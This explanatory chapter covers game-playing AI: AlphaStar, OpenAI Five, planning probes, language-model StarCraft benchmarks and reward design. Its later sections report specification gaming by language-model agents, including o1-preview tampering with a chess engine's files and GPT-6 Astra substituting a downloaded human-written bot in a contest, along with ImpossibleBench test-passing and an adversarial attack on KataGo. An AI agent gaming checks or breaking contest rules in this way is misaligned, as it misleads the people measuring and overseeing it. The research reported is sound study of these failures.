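The designers also limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute. By the game's own count of effective actions, which works differently, AlphaStar averaged 183 to 211 per minute, depending on which of the three StarCraft races it played. Human players averaged 165 to 205 but were faster in short bursts.

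### Why AlphaStar needed human games

AlphaZero learned chess starting from random moves, but Vinyals and colleagues doubted that this would work in StarCraft. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units can't use aircraft effectively until it learns to construct the right buildings and then fly the aircraft well, over thousands of steps. Until then, using aircraft makes it lose more often, so it learns by trial and error to avoid them.

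The researchers therefore began with imitation learning from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They also gave the network a summary of the human player's strategy: the first 20 units and buildings in order, plus a list of everything that appeared later. The network learned to adapt its play to the summary. The researchers then trained it further on 16,000 games won by very strong players.

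In the reinforcement learning that followed, the main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This reward was not discounted over time, so a win after 20 minutes counted as much as a win after five.

AlphaStar also received *pseudo-rewards* for following a strategy summary drawn from a human game. One was higher for a smaller *edit distance*, the number of changes needed to turn AlphaStar's build order into the human's. If the human built a pylon, a gateway, an assimilator and a cybernetics core, and AlphaStar left out the assimilator, the distance was one. The other compared which units, buildings and upgrades appeared at any point in the game. Each pseudo-reward was active only a quarter of the time, so AlphaStar also trained without them.

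Finally, training penalized AlphaStar whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. The pseudo-rewards and this penalty kept AlphaStar trying strategies that people use, including ones it could not yet play well, though neither is part of StarCraft's win condition.

The researchers tested the value of the human data by training simplified versions on one map, with the same race on both sides. The ratings below use an Elo-style scale on which a program that does nothing scores 0.

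| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| StarCraft's built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| StarCraft's built-in "elite" opponent | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

In tests of AlphaStar, an agent trained without human data was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent. The test runs were much shorter than AlphaStar's full training, so they don't show that learning from scratch is impossible. Starting from imitation was not enough either, and most of the improvement came from keeping the agent close to human strategies throughout training.

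In another test, the value function used in training received information about the opponent's units as well as AlphaStar's own. Agents trained this way won 82% of their test games, compared with 22% for agents whose value function received information only about their own side. The policy never received the extra information about the opponent, and AlphaStar does not need the value function in a match.

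### The league

Self-play can cycle through the same strategies in StarCraft, as it can in Stratego. An early attack may beat a player who invests everything in the economy, a strong defence may beat the early attack, and the investor may outgrow the defender.

AlphaStar's designers addressed this with a *league*, a growing collection of agents and saved copies of them. An agent can meet any saved copy, but it meets some more often than others. If agent A beats opponent B with probability x, the chance of choosing B is proportional to

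(1 − x)ᵖ,

where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. An agent that is struggling uses x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents near its own level. Here is an example with three opponents and p = 2:

| A's chance of beating the opponent | Share of games with (1 − x)² | Share of games with x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 71% | 32% |

If A only maximised its average result, it could ignore a rare strategy that beats it. Under the first rule, A plays most of its games against that strategy until it learns to counter it.

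The league has three kinds of agent:

- *Main agents* spend 35% of their games on self-play, 50% on saved copies from the whole league, and 15% on opponents that they have forgotten how to beat or that specialise in beating them.
- *Main exploiters* look for weaknesses in the current main agents. Once one beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a copy and resets the exploiter to the imitation network.
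- *League exploiters* look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat. They are reset only a quarter of the time.

An exploiter may be easy to beat if its opponent expects its trick. About three million rock-paper-scissors cycles involved at least one exploiter, but only around 200 involved main agents alone. Newer main agents generally beat older ones, so the league seems to have kept them from cycling through the same strategies.

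The league also made the main agents stronger. In the simplified tests, main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Pure self-play produced an agent with a rating of 1,519, close to that of main agents alone, but it won only 46% of games on average against its most difficult past version. The agent that also trained against saved copies won 71%.

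The full league trained 12 agents for 44 days, with 32 of Google's TPU chips for each agent, and saved almost 900 players.

### AlphaStar's ranking and whether the games were fair

The researchers entered AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service, with a separate network for each race. The final versions played 30 games per race:

| Race | Wins | Rating | Share of ranked players below it |
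|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

AlphaStar's three ratings are all in Grandmaster, the top league. The comparison covers about 90,000 players on the European server, so roughly 60 ranked above the Protoss network and 220 above the Zerg network. AlphaStar was therefore better than nearly all players, but the test does not show that it was better than the best professionals. The imitation network alone ranked above 84% of players.

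An earlier version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, 5–0 each in December 2018. Those results are harder to interpret because that version was not restricted to a camera view, had looser limits on its actions, and played only one race on one map. TLO was also not playing his usual race. MaNa later beat a prototype that had to use a camera.

In a test against the built-in elite opponent, imitation networks won 87% of games with a camera and 96% without one.

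The action limit appears to matter less. Halving the limit barely changed the rating of the simplified agent (1,536 instead of 1,540), and removing it lowered the rating to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents with unlimited actions spent their training on perfecting small fights and learned fewer strategies. This is reasonable evidence that AlphaStar did not win through speed alone.

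Limiting the number of actions does not limit their precision, however. A person who clicks 200 times a minute misses some targets and repeats some clicks, while AlphaStar carries out exactly the action it chose. It can select any group of units anywhere on the map. It also receives information that people have to remember or work out, such as an enemy's armour upgrades and the time until an enemy unit can attack again. AlphaStar has some disadvantages too, such as aiming within the camera's view less accurately than people do.

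Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted standard of fairness for matches between humans and AI. They set AlphaStar's limits with professional players and the game's publisher. TLO, a professional player, judged the final version's control to be excellent but not superhuman. He was also a member of the team and a co-author of the paper, so his judgment is not independent.

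DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had reached the top league "without any game restrictions". AlphaStar could use every unit and building, so the claim is accurate for the rules of the game. But the test covered only four of the seven maps then in use, and AlphaStar played only against people who had agreed to take part. Few of them could have played it often enough to look for weaknesses.

### OpenAI Five and its hand-written reward

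Dota 2 is closely related to real-time strategy games, but each player controls a single hero instead of an army. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. The heroes collect gold and buy items that make them stronger.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that uses five copies of one network, each with its own memory and hero. The game runs at 30 frames per second for about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times per match.

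With so many decisions, the final result alone teaches a learner little about which ones mattered, and the discount makes this worse. Berner and colleagues express the discount as a horizon in seconds,

H = T ÷ (1 − γ),

where T is the time between decisions (0.133 seconds) and γ is the discount per decision. A reward that arrives t seconds later counts for roughly e^(−t/H) of its value. With a horizon of three minutes, a win 20 minutes away counts for only about a thousandth of an immediate one. With 14 minutes, the longest horizon in OpenAI Five's training, it counts for about a quarter.

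The team therefore used reward shaping, with rewards for events such as collecting resources or a hero's death. They chose the events and their weights at the start of the project, based on their knowledge of Dota 2, and changed them little afterwards. These weights are human guesses, like Shannon's piece values. But Shannon's program would use its formula to choose every move, whereas OpenAI Five needed its reward formula only during training.

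The reward formula subtracts the opposing team's reward. Otherwise, two copies of the network could both collect a high reward by gathering gold and avoiding each other.

A setting called *team spirit* determines how much the five heroes share their rewards. If a hero earns r, the team's average is r̄ and team spirit is τ, the hero receives

(1 − τ) × r + τ × r̄.

Suppose that one of five heroes earns 1 point and the others earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. With a team spirit of 0.3, the hero who earned the point receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. With a team spirit of 1, all five receive 0.2. Sharing everything encourages sacrifices for the team, but it makes it harder for a hero to learn which of its actions helped. Team spirit started at 0.3 and was raised to 1 during training.

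OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the game's 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units. There are about 4.9 million ways to form two teams of five from 17 heroes, and there would be about 4.6 billion times as many with all 117. Hand-written scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities.

Training lasted ten months. The network played 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. At its peak, the system used 1,536 graphics processors just to update the network. The game and the team's software kept changing, so the researchers developed methods, which they called *surgery*, to transfer the trained network into a modified one without losing skill. They did this more than 20 times and moved to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the most important match.

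Surgery let the team keep training the original network after each change instead of starting again. The team later trained a new network from scratch in the final environment, which took two months and about a fifth of the computation used for the original. The new network beat the original in over 98% of games.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%, including 3,140 that its opponents abandoned. Without the abandoned games, its win rate is still about 99%. The public games are stronger evidence of its robustness than the two games against OG, because 3,193 teams had a chance to try unusual tactics, and 29 of them won at least once.

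| | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | Win, draw or loss | Hand-weighted events, including the result |
| Human games | 971,000 recordings | None |
| Opponents in training | A league with exploiters | Its current and earlier versions |
| View of the game | Detailed only within a camera | All visible information at once |
| Parts of the game left out | None, but four maps in the test | 100 heroes and some items |
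| Result against people | Above 99.8% of ranked players | Beat the world champions 2–0 |

People supplied AlphaStar and OpenAI Five with a great deal of knowledge, AlphaStar mostly through recorded games and OpenAI Five through its reward formula and scripts. Luo and colleagues class both as specialists because each system's observations, rewards and training were specific to one game.

### Do these networks plan ahead?

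OpenAI Five uses minimax to choose heroes before a match starts. The two teams take turns choosing, and the program has a predicted chance of winning for each possible pair of lineups, so it can pick the hero that gives it the best chance if the opponent responds with its best picks. Once the match begins, the network chooses actions directly.

OpenAI Five could still plan internally, by working out later steps within its calculations. To look for this, Berner and colleagues trained small additional networks to make predictions from OpenAI Five's memory. One predicted whether it would win, and another predicted which enemy buildings each hero would soon help destroy.

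During the first game against OG, the predicted probability that two heroes would help destroy a tower rose as they attacked it and fell to zero when human players chased them away. The memory therefore contained information about what the heroes were likely to do next. But the experiment does not show that OpenAI Five used this information to choose its actions, since an experienced spectator could make similar predictions without controlling the heroes.

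Researchers have tested this more directly in simpler games by changing a network's internal activity and observing what it does. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used a network from Leela Chess Zero without its search. They slightly altered positions from chess puzzles and copied parts of the network's activity from each altered position into the original. Copying the activity for the square where the player's following move would land was unusually likely to spoil the network's choice of current move. They could also predict that following move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

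The network therefore takes at least one later move into account. However, the experiment used only puzzles that had one clearly best line and that the network could solve but a weaker network could not. The result doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions, or that it compares several lines as a search does.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Bush, Chung and colleagues, examines an agent for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Planning matters in Sokoban because a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. The agent learned by trial and error, without a model of the game or a search program. The researchers could tell from its internal activity which route it would take and in which directions it would push the boxes. When they changed this activity to represent a different route, the agent often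 followed the new one. Its plans also improved when it had extra time to calculate before moving.

The Sokoban result is good evidence that a network can learn to plan without being programmed to search. But a Sokoban level is small and fully visible, with no opponents, and the agent's network repeats its internal calculation several times per move. These conditions probably make planning easier to learn. AlphaStar faces hidden enemies and has much less time. It is still unknown whether AlphaStar plans internally or has learned such good reactions that it rarely needs to.

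### Language models in StarCraft

Language-model agents have the opposite problem. They can write out a plan in words, but the game continues while they do it.

In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had current models play the original StarCraft with its Brood War expansion against one another. The project is one developer's work and covers 171 matches, exactly enough for 19 configurations to play each other once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won all 18 of its games at its highest reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model thinks. Swerdlow still judged that no model played above beginner level. He thought a beginner who built cannons next to the enemy base early on would have beaten all of them. He did not test this, and the win rates only compare the models with one another.

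The models' mistakes support his judgement. They sent new units into defended bases one or two at a time instead of gathering an army first. Some divided the work among agents for the economy, production and the army, but these agents hardly communicated, so the army agent had no information that more units were coming when it attacked.

Other mistakes came from slow reasoning. When a model sent one worker to harass the enemy base, its opponent might spend dozens of seconds choosing a response while neglecting everything else. In one 43-minute game, xAI's Grok 4.6 issued only six batches of commands and never built a combat unit.

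Less thinking did not reliably help, though:

| Model and reasoning effort | Wins out of 18 | Actions per minute | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest | 18 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 16 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 14 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest | 11 | 8.0 | $3.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 13 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 12 | 18.1 | $9.23 |

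Astra won more games when it thought longer and acted less often. Sol's results show no clear pattern, and a difference of one or two wins in 18 games could easily be chance. All of these action rates are far below AlphaStar's average of about 190, although actions are counted differently in the two games.

### What a slow response costs

Researchers can separate poor decisions from late ones by running the same game twice, once with the clock stopped while the model thinks and once with it running. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *The World Won't Wait* with RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six types of simple game, including Snake, Tetris and Mario. The models receive text descriptions and choose from the legal actions. While a model thinks, its previous action stays in effect.

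The *action age*, the time between the observation and the new action taking effect, is the delay that matters. In one Snake game, turning left was safe when the model received the board. The snake moved every 667 milliseconds, but the response took 824 milliseconds. The snake had moved down a row by the time it turned, and the turn killed it.

Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, with Jev, a faster model that only scores a list of choices. With the clock stopped, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six game types. With the clock running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100, while Jev averaged 13.51. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds to respond. AlphaStar would typically have made about 50 observations in that time.

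The order reversed, but speed alone did not produce good play:

| Model | Average response time (seconds) | Score with the clock running |
|---|---|---|
| StartLux 27B | 0.82 | 16.62 |
| Jev | 0.52 | 13.51 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | 1.60 | 5.95 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 7.72 | 2.44 |
| Open-Jev-2B | 0.41 | 1.65 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 18.97 | 1.51 |

Open-Jev-2B responded about 46 times as fast as GPT-6.1-sol and scored almost the same. *GameWorld* (2026) reports a similar result for two versions of one model in games that did not pause. The smaller version was much faster but made slightly less progress, and both rarely completed a task.

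The penalty for slow thinking depends on the game. *AutoPILOT* (2026) separates games in which an idle player gets hurt from those in which an idle player only loses time. StarCraft clearly belongs to the first group, since an undefended base can fall within a minute. The penalty also depends on whether the opponent is slow. *OmniGameArena* (2026) paused the game while the models thought and then added the delay to the game's clock. When two models played each other under this rule, each made only about 18 moves per game instead of 42. Scores were lower and draws more frequent, but the ranking of the models changed little. The models in Brood War Bench also had slow opponents, which probably hid much of the penalty for their own slow thinking.

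These measurements also depend on the provider's hardware, because faster hardware makes a model respond sooner without changing its decisions. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, therefore advances the game by a fixed amount for each piece of text the model generates. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the results no longer show how a model would do in a real match.

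One remedy is to do the slow thinking between games. Pan and colleagues used GPT-6.1-sol as a teacher for Jev. The teacher studied recordings of Jev's failures, tried out corrections with the clock stopped, and wrote short instructions, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again. Jev then tested draft instructions at full speed, and the researchers kept a new version only if it raised the score on separate tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, without any change to its weights. The gain depended on the teacher trying out corrections. When it wrote instructions from the recordings alone, the score was 13.08 after one round.

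AlphaStar and OpenAI Five divide the work in a similar way, but they store what they have learned in their weights instead of in written instructions. Small trained networks can be extremely fast. *Faynt* (2026) describes policies for the fighting game Melee that choose an action within a single frame (16.67 milliseconds at 60 frames per second) on ordinary data-centre graphics processors. GPT-6.1-sol would take more than 1,100 frames to give its first response.

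## When the stated goal differs from the intended one

AlphaStar's main reward came from winning, while OpenAI Five also received rewards for events that its designers associated with winning. OpenAI Five still learned to win, but other systems have learned to collect such rewards instead of playing the game as intended.

### Wins and scores

In chess, the stated goal matches the intended one, because a program aims for checkmate and people use the same rule to decide who has won. Checkmate can't be partly achieved, and it ends the game, so a program can't get it twice. A program trained only on results may play in a style that nobody expected, but if it wins, it has done what its designers wanted.

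A score is easier to exploit than a single win-or-loss result because it can rise many times in one game, often for events that a player can repeat. Game designers choose these events to entertain people, who already know that the aim of a race is to finish first, but a learning system receives only the score. Shaped rewards have the same weakness because they give credit for steps toward a goal, whether or not the player reaches it.

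"Don't lose" is a weaker goal than "win". In 2013, the computer scientist Tom Murphy wrote a program that looked for numbers in a Nintendo console's memory that went up while a person played, then searched for button presses that increased them. It was very bad at Tetris, and just before the pieces reached the top of the screen, it paused the game and never resumed. Pausing kept it from losing, and it had no win to aim for because Tetris can go on indefinitely.

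### The boat that did not finish the race

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, not by moving along the course. The researchers used this score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well the agent raced.

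The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course. It did not finish the race, yet its average score was about 20% higher than human players'.

This agent scored better than people on the measure used in training, so more training would only have made it circle more efficiently. The researchers also hadn't altered the game's score, whereas in Ms. Pac-Man, clipping the rewards made pellets more rewarding than ghosts. Clark and Amodei suggested giving such agents human demonstrations or feedback, or training them on many racing games first so that they would learn that finishing usually matters.

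### Bonuses that don't pay for going in circles

Researchers knew about this problem by the 1990s. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) mentions a simulated cyclist that received a bonus for riding towards its destination but no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in small circles near the start. In a football simulation, a player rewarded for touching the ball learned to vibrate next to it, touching it as often as possible.

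The paper asks which bonuses a designer can add without changing the best policy. Its answer is a bonus of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state before an action, s′ is the state after it and γ is the discount. Φ, called the *potential*, gives each state a number, much as an evaluation function does. The player gains a bonus by moving to a state with a higher potential and pays it back by returning.

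For example, suppose a boat starts a race at point A and must go to B and then C. From C it can return to A or cross the finish line, which ends the race and earns 10 points. The discount factor is 0.9 per move, so finishing on the third move is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

Suppose a designer adds 4 points every time the boat reaches B. Each lap takes three moves, so each lap's bonus is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 times as much as the one before. A boat that circles forever collects 4 ÷ (1 − 0.729) ≈ 14.8, while a boat that finishes at the first opportunity collects 4 + 8.1 = 12.1.

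Now suppose that the designer uses a potential of 0 at A, 5 at B, 10 at C and 0 after the finish. The bonuses for the moves in one lap are:

- A to B: 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5
- B to C: 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4
- C to A: 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10

With discounting, the lap is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 4 − 0.81 × 10 = 0. The boat still gets an early signal that B and C are on the right route, but returning to A cancels its gains.

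| Reward | Circling forever | Finishing at the first opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Finish only | 0 | 8.1 |
| Finish, plus 4 points at B | 14.8 | 12.1 |
| Finish, plus the potential-based bonus | 0 | 8.1 |

This works for any route because the intermediate potentials cancel out. After n moves, the discounted bonuses add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀),

where s₀ is the first state and sₙ the last. The starting potential is the same for every policy. The other term shrinks towards zero in a game that continues forever, and it is exactly zero if the game ends in a state with a potential of zero. Every policy therefore receives the same total bonus, so the bonus can't make a worse policy look better.

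Ng and his co-authors also proved that if a designer knows nothing about a game's rules and rewards, no other form of bonus is safe, because it will change the best policy in some game. Many other bonuses still do no harm in a particular game. If the designer in our example had given 1 point at B, circling would earn about 3.7 and finishing 9.1. DreamerV3's rewards for Minecraft items were also safe from this kind of loop, because each item earned a reward only once per episode.

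The theorem guarantees only that a potential-based bonus preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. Adding such a bonus to the CoastRunners score would therefore leave circling in the lagoon as the best policy.

The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning either. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the game. A misleading potential can slow learning by drawing the player towards states that only look promising. The theorem also doesn't cover the policy a system has reached when training stops, which is usually well short of the best one.

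The potential must also be set to zero when the game ends. Suppose that a time limit stops the boat at C after two moves and the potential there is not set to zero. The boat keeps a bonus of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, the same amount it would have earned by finishing the race. OpenAI Five's designers modelled its reward loosely on potential-based shaping but acknowledged that the guarantee did not apply to it.

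### A correct reward can teach the wrong goal

The CoastRunners agent learned to maximise the wrong reward, but a system can also learn to pursue something else when its reward is right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The player starts on the left and has to get past pits and monsters to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns the only reward and ends the level.

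During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. In the test levels, it was somewhere else. The agent still jumped over the pits and avoided the monsters, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, sometimes touching the coin by accident on the way.

The reward was the same in both tests and matched exactly what the researchers wanted. But in every training level, running to the right end led to the coin, so an agent that pursued the coin and one that just ran right would have earned the same reward. Running right was probably also easier to learn than recognising a coin.

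The two failures look similar on screen, but a designer can tell them apart by checking the reward. The boat received a high reward while it circled, so its designers needed a different reward. The CoinRun agent received no reward when it ran past the coin, so its reward was fine and its training levels were the problem. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places in some training levels, the agent missed it less often. They separately counted the levels in which the agent died or got stuck, because those were failures of skill.

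Their other experiments showed the same pattern. In one game, the player used keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In a test with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. In a maze game, the agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent often went to the corner anyway.

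An agent that learned the wrong goal in training may keep pursuing it even when it is penalised during the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner and kept doing so while it lost points.

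These experiments show what the agents did, but they don't establish what goal the networks represented internally. "Reach the end wall" and "keep moving right" would produce much the same behaviour in CoinRun. Distinguishing these goals would require further tests, such as levels with the wall somewhere else.

### Agents that can reach the computer

AlphaZero can affect the result of a game only through its moves on the board. Its win condition is safe partly because the program cannot access the software that applies the rules. When a system can affect this software, even a clear win condition can lead to unintended behavior.

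*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes an early example. Students had written programs to play five in a row on an unlimited board. One program, developed by artificial evolution, began making moves extremely far away. Its opponents tried to represent a board large enough to include those moves, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. The program had no understanding of computer memory, but it played this way because the evolutionary process kept the versions that won.

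Language-model agents can deliberately exploit a difference between the stated and intended goals if their harness lets them run commands on the same computer as the game. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research tested this in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025). They gave models general access to a computer and told them to win against a chess engine that was much too strong for them to beat by ordinary play.

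OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 45 of 122 runs (37%) and won seven games this way. DeepSeek R1 also did so unprompted, though less often. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not do the same kind of extended reasoning, tampered only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

The experiment shows that the agents could satisfy the program that checked the result without playing chess the way the researchers intended. It doesn't show how often models would cheat in a game they could win fairly, because the strong engine left them few other ways to follow the instruction. All these models also date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

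### Someone else's bot in a StarCraft contest

A more recent case comes from StarSkirmish, a contest Kai McPheeters created to test how well language models can program a StarCraft player. Unlike in Brood War Bench, the models do not issue commands during a game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that each model has an hour to write a program, or bot, that plays the Protoss race. According to Playtech's *GPT-6 Astra nu a reușit să bată oamenii la StarCraft*, the models can also run practice games and study records of them to find problems in their code.

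The contest's scoring scale gives 100 points to Stardust, a bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote in 2020. Clubic's *GPT-6 Astra a tenté de tricher à StarCraft* reports that no language model had written a better one. Stardust was a demanding standard, since it had won a 2020 competition for StarCraft bots, according to the organisers' page, CILab's *2020 Result* (2020).

The incident happened on 2 October 2026 in Hillclimb, a longer version of the contest. Playtech says this version has no one-hour limit. The models improve their bots step by step and advance through five levels of opponents, with Stardust and another strong bot, PurpleWave, at the top. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were competing against each other and against bots written by people.

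After repeated losses to these bots, Astra downloaded a copy of Stardust and used it in place of its own bot. McPheeters announced that he was restoring an earlier version of Astra's code to keep the copy from contaminating it, and he let the model continue. Kotzer reports that McPheeters said a few hours later that Astra could now beat top-tier bots. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes a post from two days after the incident in which he asked whether Astra could avoid "going 0 — 1000", and his reply two hours later that "the answer was no."

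Stardust's victories would have met StarCraft's win condition, because the bot would really have destroyed the enemy's buildings. But McPheeters wanted to measure how well a model can write a bot, and Clubic points out that every win with Stardust would have been Nielsen's. The score would have risen without any improvement in the ability it was supposed to measure, like the boat's score in the lagoon.

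Human programmers have caused a similar problem. Stardust's licence lets people reuse the code but forbids them to enter modified copies in StarCraft AI competitions without the author's written consent. The project page, *Stardust*, explains that barely altered copies of the author's previous bot, Locutus, flooded tournaments in 2018.

McPheeters wrote that Astra "got frustrated" with its stronger opponents, and headlines repeated this. Playtech rightly cautions that there is no evidence of frustration. Astra's actions show only that it switched to a stronger bot after losing. McPheeters's account describes a single incident, so we can't calculate from it how often Astra would do this.

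### Loose instructions

Critics of such experiments argue that loose instructions encourage this behaviour. An instruction to win the game doesn't forbid touching the software, and someone who gives a model access to a computer presumably wants it to use that access. Programmers often want an agent to find an unexpected way around an obstacle. On this view, the models in the chess experiment didn't disregard a rule, because the researchers had left it out.

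The objection has some merit in the chess case, but most people would understand without being told that winning at chess means playing chess. The models also received much the same request but behaved differently, so the wording alone can't explain why o1-preview tampered without a hint while GPT-4o needed one.

According to Bauer, in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot*, the StarCraft contest allowed models to practise against established bots but expressly forbade them to read the bots' source code. If Astra's instructions included this rule, the model broke it, and the defence that its instructions were loose fails. That defence is more plausible if the rule appeared only in the public description of the contest.

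Wording can change how often models look for such shortcuts. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) gave three reasoning models a written description of a tic-tac-toe game that they could not win by legitimate play. Under the ordinary wording, o3-mini proposed exploiting the system in 37.1% of trials and o1 in 17.5%. When the instructions asked for "creative" solutions, the rate across all three models rose to 77.3%. The models could only describe what they would do, which may have made them more likely to propose an exploit.

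Forbidding shortcuts has had mixed results, though the evidence comes from programming rather than games. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave models tasks whose automatic tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by disobeying. On short programming problems, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's pass rate from more than 80% to about 1%. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 still passed about half the time under strict instructions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that even after OpenAI's o3 was told not to exploit flaws in one task, it still did so in most attempts.

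An organiser can also limit what the agent can do. Clubic infers that Astra must have had network access to download Stardust. Without it, Astra could not have fetched the code, however it interpreted the rules. A chess experiment can keep the official position on a separate computer that accepts only legal moves, which gives a language model the same restricted set of actions as AlphaZero.

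## Adapting to new opponents, changed rules and unseen games

AlphaStar can defend against an attack it has never encountered, but a trick that beats it once will probably work again. People use "adapt" to mean both handling a new attack and learning to counter a repeated one, although these are different abilities.

*Responding* within a game means choosing different actions because the position or the opponent's play is different. *Retraining* means that developers adjust the program's weights or edit its code, usually between games. *Learning a new game while playing it* means working out its controls, rules and goal from what happens.

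| System | Responding within a game | Changing after a loss | Learning an unseen game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines such as Stockfish | Searches each new position | Developers edit the code or train a new network | Cannot; a programmer must first write the rules |
| Trained specialists such as AlphaStar | The network reacts to what it has observed so far | Developers train it further | Cannot without a new training run |
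| Language-model agents | The model reasons about each observation | The harness can keep notes on what went wrong | Can in some games, without any change to the weights |

A minimax engine such as Stockfish chooses its moves from the position alone and assumes the opponent will make the strongest reply. It therefore doesn't set a trap just because a beginner would fall into it, and it doesn't play more carefully against a player who has beaten it before.

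### An attacker that beats KataGo

KataGo, a free Go program trained by self-play with a method based on AlphaZero's, is much stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it.

The attacker was rewarded for beating copies of KataGo whose weights were frozen, so KataGo couldn't learn from its losses. It began against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. In self-play, a Go program searches for moves by assuming that its opponent plays as it would, but the attacker used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

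Suppose that the attacker is considering a move that loses to one correct reply and wins against everything else. Minimax gives it a value of −1, because it assumes the correct reply. If KataGo's network finds that reply only 10% of the time, the attacker's search gives the move a value of

0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (+1) = 0.8.

The attacker therefore learns to play bad moves that happen to work against KataGo.

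The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the strict scoring rules used for computer Go. Go players objected that any person would have counted the position as a win for KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from making this mistake and trained a new attacker, which won by capturing stones.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker starts a small group in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of stones, which the attacker then gradually encloses from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones, but it evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late. One possible but unconfirmed explanation is that the network counts the empty points around a group by passing information from stone to stone, and counts some of them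 twice when the group forms a loop.

The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet the attacker plays Go so poorly that ordinary amateurs can beat it. A single rating can't describe these results, because KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the attacker and the attacker beats KataGo.

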